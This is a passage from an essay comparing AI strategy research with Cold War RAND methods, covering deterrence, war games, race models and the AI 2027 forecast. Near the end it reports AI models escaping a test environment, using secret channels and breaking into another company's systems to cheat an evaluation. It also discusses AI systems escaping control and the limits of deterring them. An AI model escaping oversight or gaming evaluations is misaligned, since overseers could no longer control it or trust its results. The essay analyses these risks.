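A country could instead prepare to survive a rival's lead in AI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. Frelinger and Mueller want the country to avoid disaster whoever gets ahead, so that its leaders do not feel they must strike or win first. They do not aim to win the race or slow it down.

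In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) gives another reason for resilience. A country's long-run advantage depends on what it gains from AI minus what it loses through accidents, misuse and disruption, so a country that copes well with failures might do better than one that builds the most advanced system.

Rideout closely resembles RAND's advice in the 1950s to protect American bombers. But a surviving bomber can retaliate, while a surviving data centre only lets its owner carry on working, so the threat of retaliation still has to come from nuclear or other forces. Protecting data centres would also take away a rival's means of stopping a project it feared, and might tempt the rival to attack before the protection was finished.

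Mazarr's proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, adds diplomacy. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects and would work together against shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Each would watch the other's progress closely, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and prepare its whole society for disruption, from better cybersecurity to training people for emergencies. He models this preparation on secure retaliation, so that an attacker would never believe it could get away with an attack.

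Mazarr accepts that the promises would be hard to trust and says they could only be a basis for further measures. His strategy also needs good intelligence, which he doubts MAIM could rely on, though an intelligence mistake is less dangerous when nobody has threatened to attack. A more serious objection is that the race continues if each country invests more whenever the other does. A secure second strike works without matching the rival's arsenal, but Mazarr wants each country to keep up with its rival as well as be resilient. Neither resilience nor parity would necessarily protect anyone from a superintelligence that escaped human control.

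### Would anyone start a war to stop an AI project?

Rendall and colleagues point out that countries have sometimes started preventive wars because they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage. An AI programme could cause the same fear, especially if it were visibly and rapidly improving itself. During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war to stop a change in the balance of power, and a government that expected to lose its independence might accept more.

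There are strong reasons to doubt it, though. An attack might fail to stop the project, and the leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and would find it hard to justify a war over research that looked harmless. The United States chose not to attack either the Soviet bomb programme or the missiles in Cuba, although those threats were much easier to understand.

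A deliberate attack with no prior crisis therefore seems unlikely unless leaders become much more certain that a rival is about to gain a decisive lead. AI is more likely to worsen a crisis that began over something else. Taiwan, which China claims, makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so a government that thought AI would decide the future balance of power would have more reason to fight over the island. Secret cyberattacks could add to the danger, because a government might enter the crisis unaware that its forces were already compromised, and so overestimate its chance of winning.

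## What can AI strategy research learn from Cold War methods?

No country has yet won a race to AGI, so researchers rely on models, exercises and analogies to predict how governments would behave in one. RAND's strategists used much the same methods, and researchers can now judge in hindsight how well they did.

### Two research communities

Like the Cold War strategists, AI strategy researchers study a new technology and fear an event that has never happened. *We're all going to die?* (Gunitsky, 2026) distinguishes risk, where the odds of each outcome are known, from uncertainty, where there are no cases from which to work them out, and places existential threats in the second category. When Geoffrey Hinton gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI will destroy humanity, he is expressing personal confidence rather than calculating odds as one could for a lottery. The same was true of anyone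 in the 1950s who estimated the likelihood of a Soviet attack.

Secrecy left RAND's analysts with little data on Soviet bombers, but they had detailed data on American ones. Because of secrecy, researchers outside the AI companies often know little about unreleased models in their own country, and even less about those in rival countries.

RAND depended mainly on the Air Force for funding. AI strategy research has more funding sources, but some of the funders have a stake in the results. AI Frontiers lists the Defense Department, several foundations and Anthropic, which develops AI models, among the funders of work on AI and nuclear war. OpenAI has published its own analysis of AI and deterrence. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI relies partly on philanthropic gifts and states that donors have no influence over its findings. But funders can still shape a field by choosing which questions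 to pay for.

The largest difference is who owns the technology. The Air Force owned the bombers and could order shelters for them, whereas private companies build AI. Even after an analyst convinces a government that a project is dangerous, the government must still persuade or compel the company to act.

AI also changes much faster. Wohlstetter thought analysts could usefully look ten or fifteen years ahead. In one scenario in OpenAI's analysis, AI speeds up submarine-detection research tenfold from 2030. Ten years of research would then equal a century at the old pace, and detection science would overtake America's new submarines before the last of them went on its first patrol. The tenfold figure is an assumption, but even a much smaller speed-up would make it hard to trust a study of submarine basing that looks ten years ahead.

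### What RAND got right and wrong

RAND's most durable finding was that the size of a force matters less than how much of it would survive an attack. The finding gave the Air Force something specific to do, and it remained sound even though the accompanying forecasts of Soviet missiles were badly wrong.

The strategists also deserve credit for the idea that enemies share an interest in stability. Schelling and Morton Halperin explained it in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). Schelling was also among those who recommended the direct communications link that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* extends the idea to agreements about human involvement in early-warning systems. It cites the November 2024 understanding between Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons.

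RAND did worse at predicting the opponent. Its analysts tended to plan against the most damaging attack the Soviet Union could make, and the missile gap showed how far such estimates could exceed actual Soviet strength.

American forecasts also underestimated Soviet forces. In the 1970s Wohlstetter compared the Pentagon's forecasts of Soviet forces during the 1960s with what the Soviet Union had built. The top of the forecast range reached the true number in only nine of 51 comparisons. The historian Michael Howard, whom Zarate and Sokolski quote, thought this work did a great deal of good by exposing muddled thinking about the arms race, though he disliked how fiercely Wohlstetter pursued his opponents. Analysts who had learned from the missile gap to assume a smaller threat would have been wrong again, so they needed to keep checking their forecasts against what happened.

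Some results were also more precise than the data behind them. RAND calculated that the Soviet Union would need 16,800 missiles to overcome the bomber shelters, at a time when nobody knew how accurate those missiles would be. Enthoven and Smith later wrote that their office at the Pentagon preferred to be "roughly right than precisely wrong". The 16,800 figure was useful as a rough estimate, since all that mattered was that it was far more than the Soviet Union could build.

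### Coercion in Vietnam

The Vietnam War tested the theory of compellence. According to Fred Kaplan's *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983), John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon official, asked his friend Schelling in 1964 how to design a bombing campaign against North Vietnam. They looked for an activity that the North could stop, that the United States would quickly see had stopped, and that the North could not simply resume once the bombing ended. They talked for more than an hour without finding one. Schelling advised that if bombing did not work within three weeks, it never would. The campaign, Rolling Thunder, began in March 1965 and lasted more than three and a half years.

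In the summer of 1966, a group of scientists advising the Pentagon found that bombing North Vietnam had no measurable effect on its ability to support the war in the South. Robert Pape argued in 1990 that the bombing failed because guerrillas needed few supplies, so it could not deny them what they were fighting for. When the North switched to a conventional invasion in 1972, its army needed fuel and heavy weapons, and bombing became much more effective.

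Schelling doesn't deserve all the blame for the campaign. President Johnson escalated gradually partly because he feared bringing China into the war, and Schelling himself had explained why compellence is hard. But the theory treated bombing as a message and gave officials little help in judging whether the other side would understand it. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling described the American air raids of August 1964 as a fitting reply to attacks on American ships in the Gulf of Tonkin. The second of those attacks almost certainly never happened. North Vietnamese leaders knew that, so they could hardly have seen the raids as the measured response Americans intended.

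RAND had better evidence about the enemy in Vietnam than in any of its nuclear studies, but its analysts still disagreed about what it meant. Its staff conducted about 2,400 interviews with prisoners, defectors and others, as Mai Elliott describes in *RAND in Southeast Asia* (2010). Leon Gouré, who took over the interview project in late 1964, told officials that air power was wearing down the guerrillas' morale, which the Air Force was glad to hear. Konrad Kellen read the same transcripts and concluded that the guerrillas would not give up.

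War games did better. According to H. R. McMaster's *Dereliction of Duty* (1997), the Joint Chiefs ran two games in 1964, called SIGMA, in which American teams bombed North Vietnam, but the North kept supporting the insurgency and the United States was drawn towards a large ground war. Senior officials took part in the second game that September. Less than six months later the United States began bombing the North, with much the same result. Two games are not enough to show that gaming predicts well, but in this case officials had a warning and did not act on it.

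### The critics and the replies

Vietnam confirmed Brodie's doubt about his former colleagues. In *War and Politics* (1973) he complained that the economists among them knew little diplomatic or military history and often lacked political sense. They could compare the costs of two ways of fighting a war, but that comparison could not establish whether the war was worth fighting.

The political scientist Philip Green had gone further in *Deadly Logic* (1966), arguing that deterrence theorists passed off political and moral choices as technical findings. Someone who calculates the cheapest way to deter the Soviet Union has already accepted that it wants to attack and that threatening its cities is a legitimate way to stop it.

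Kahn answered people who found such work cold by asking, "Would you prefer a warm, human error?" That addresses the complaint about tone but not Green's, because a cold calculation can also be wrong. Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar of international relations, gave a better defence in *Strategic Studies and Its Critics* (1968). Bull had himself mocked the theorists' rational "strategic man" as "a university professor of unusual intellectual subtlety", but he argued that most of the attacks on strategists were misplaced. He said that strategists knew people were not always rational, and assumed rationality to work out what would follow from it. He added that governments would go on making decisions about nuclear weapons whether or not anyone analysed those decisions, and that the older, unanalysed strategic thinking had been no more moral or realistic.

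Bull was right that the work was valuable, and Brodie was right that it had limits. Assuming that an attacker is rational does little harm in a study of where to base bombers, because shelters also protect them against a reckless attacker. The assumption does much more harm in a plan to change another government's mind, because the plan's success depends on how that government thinks.

### Exercises about AI

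RAND now studies AI crises mainly through exercises it calls "Day After" games. It has participants play the cabinet-level committee of the National Security Council, gives them a crisis caused by advanced AI, and asks them what the president should do. It has run hundreds of simulations in all.

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran a scenario four times in which AI agents that nobody controls attack the United States. Working out who or what was responsible became one of the participants' main needs. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten exercises with 119 participants about an AI-designed virus that escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. The newest report, by Sytsma and colleagues (2026), draws on 26 games about severe economic disruption and collects the plans and capabilities players thought the government would need beforehand. In *Insights from table-top exercises in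 Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe exercises they ran in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials in each session.

In a scenario about rival crash programmes, Predd and colleagues found that players' advice depended on how much time they thought was left, which depended in turn on what they meant by AGI. Officials in a real crisis could therefore spend hours arguing about policy when they actually disagree about the definition of AGI.

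Rich Girven of RAND presents the games as a way to get structured feedback in a field that is still largely speculative. That is fair as long as the feedback is about how people respond, but a game cannot show that its scenario is likely, because its designers wrote the scenario. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, similarly criticizes research on AI and escalation for basing its claims on literature reviews, scenarios and illustrative games designed to give perspective.

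A later event allows a partial check of the RAND exercise. Gunitsky recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment, communicated through secret channels and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. RAND had published its scenario about uncontrolled agents nine months earlier. The exercise put no date or probability on such an event, so the resemblance does not count as a successful forecast. A proper test would compare what officials did that July with what the players had recommended.

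Who plays the opponent also matters. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door Chinese–American crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw the same actions as preparations for combat. Americans playing both sides might never have discovered this misunderstanding.

Using a language model as the opponent in a war game revives Hedley Bull's complaint that strategists imagined an adversary who reasoned like a professor. In November 2025 the National Security Institute at George Mason University tested an AI adversary on NATO defence attachés in a fictional Arctic crisis. *Playing the Adversary* (2026) warns that such opponents can be too rational and neglect leaders' psychology and domestic politics. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, is more worried about games in which a model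 is also the umpire, because it then determines both what a country attempts and whether the attempt works. Matlin would use these games to find faults in AI advisers, but would keep the results out of real planning until someone had made an auditable case that the results were safe to rely on.

### Scenarios and race models

The best-known AI scenario is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. It describes month by month how an American company automates AI research in 2027. In one ending, the race with China continues and AI kills nearly everyone. In the other, the leading developers slow down and keep control. The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and on numerical forecasts.

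Those numbers allowed a critic who writes as "titotal" to find a serious flaw. One version of the forecast extrapolated the length of task that AI could complete. The first doubling took 4.5 months and each later one took 10 per cent less time than the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then

4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months,

so the model reached tasks of unlimited length in under four years wherever it started. Suppose that automating research requires 12 doublings. This takes about 32 months. If today's AI were a thousand times worse, ten more doublings would be necessary, but they would add only about eight months. With a constant doubling time they would add 45. The assumption of accelerating doublings was doing nearly all the work, and the data on current AI hardly any.

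This shows where the disagreement lies, but not that the forecast was too early, because progress may really accelerate. The authors later replaced the model. They also graded their predictions for 2025 and estimated that the measurable ones were coming true at about two-thirds of the predicted pace. Those predictions cover only the opening of the story, but few of the Cold War strategists ever graded their own.

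Formal models of an AI race have the opposite weakness, because their logic is easy to check but they predict little that anyone can observe yet. Their conclusions also differ. Root's model ends in mutual sabotage, while Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, conclude that restraint is the rational choice for each side. Both models can be free of mistakes, since their results follow from what each side is assumed to gain and fear. RAND's prisoner's dilemma model is meant to be "mathematically neutral", and its algebra is, but Green would have pointed out that somebody still chose to describe the race as two governments deciding whether to accelerate, which leaves out the companies.

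### Have international relations scholars ignored AI?

Gunitsky complained in September 2026 that he had seen almost nobody in his field ask how a threat to all of humanity affects world politics. He named one exception, Nathan Sears, who died in 2023 at 35, soon after finishing a dissertation on the subject.

Gunitsky's description of the field is too strong, because scholars have studied AI a good deal. A year earlier, Kreps and colleagues had published a collection of papers on the AGI race by scholars of international security, including Fearon. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, wrote about the military consequences, though he admitted that he could not judge how soon AGI might come. Ingvild Bode reviewed the wider literature on AI and found that it centres on the balance of power, disinformation, governance and ethics. Extinction is not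 among these main topics, which supports Gunitsky's point about it.

He also doubts that deterrence theory suits the danger that worries him most, an AI system that escapes control. A state can be deterred because it has cities to lose, but such a system has none. People could threaten to shut it down, but this works only if the system expects the punishment and cares about surviving, and copies may be running elsewhere. He would rather borrow from research on how civilians control armies, which are also more capable than the civilians in some ways and dangerous if they rebel. Rulers who fear a coup often promote loyal officers over able ones and split up the chain of command, which makes the army safer for them but worse at fighting. Restrictions on AI systems also trade capability for safety. The analogy is promising, though rulers roughly understand their soldiers' motives, and an AI system's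 may be harder to understand.

Farrell (2026), in *International relations has a problem with the future*, argues that international relations scholars cannot test predictions against one another early in a period of rapid change, so they should produce many incompatible accounts of the future and help governments prepare for several of them. This would guard against planning for a single enemy with a single strategy, which RAND sometimes did. But it could also prevent scholars from ever being proved wrong, unless they say which events would count against each account.

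### Practices worth copying

Wohlstetter's habit of finding the point at which a recommendation fails is the easiest Cold War method to adopt. RAND's race model illustrates it, using the earlier values of 100 for coming first and 20 for coming second and subtracting 12 from each side's payoff for the extra danger. If a country that holds back still has a 30 per cent chance of beating a rival that accelerates, both countries race. A mutual pause can hold if that chance is above 35 per cent, or if it stays at 30 per cent but coming second is worth more than 40. Nobody can estimate such quantities to within five percentage points, so reporting only that both countries race would mislead readers. They need the thresholds to know what to find out.

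Researchers should also give the opponent's organisations and politics as much attention as its capabilities. RAND moved in this direction when Andrew Marshall began to study the Soviet military as a collection of bureaucracies with their own habits. For AI, this means asking how a company's managers, a ministry and a head of government would each respond to the same warning, preferably with people from the other country taking part.

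A finding that displeases the people who paid for it deserves some extra trust, as the bomber-basing studies did. When a finding suits them, as Gouré's did, someone with a different sponsor should review the same evidence. In 1963 Wohlstetter advised extreme scepticism whenever a sweeping prediction came with a call for "urgent and sweeping action". His own "The Delicate Balance of Terror" came close to combining the two, as do some arguments for racing to AGI and for stopping it. Such a prediction may still be right, but researchers should question it harder before accepting it.

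Finally, forecasts are much easier to judge if forecasters write them down before the event. Roberta Wohlstetter found that the warnings of Pearl Harbor looked unmistakable only after the attack. Before running an exercise on an AI crisis, a research group could record what it expects officials to do, which signs would show that the crisis was beginning, and how likely it thinks each sign is to appear within a year. AI changes so quickly that the group could soon check its forecasts.
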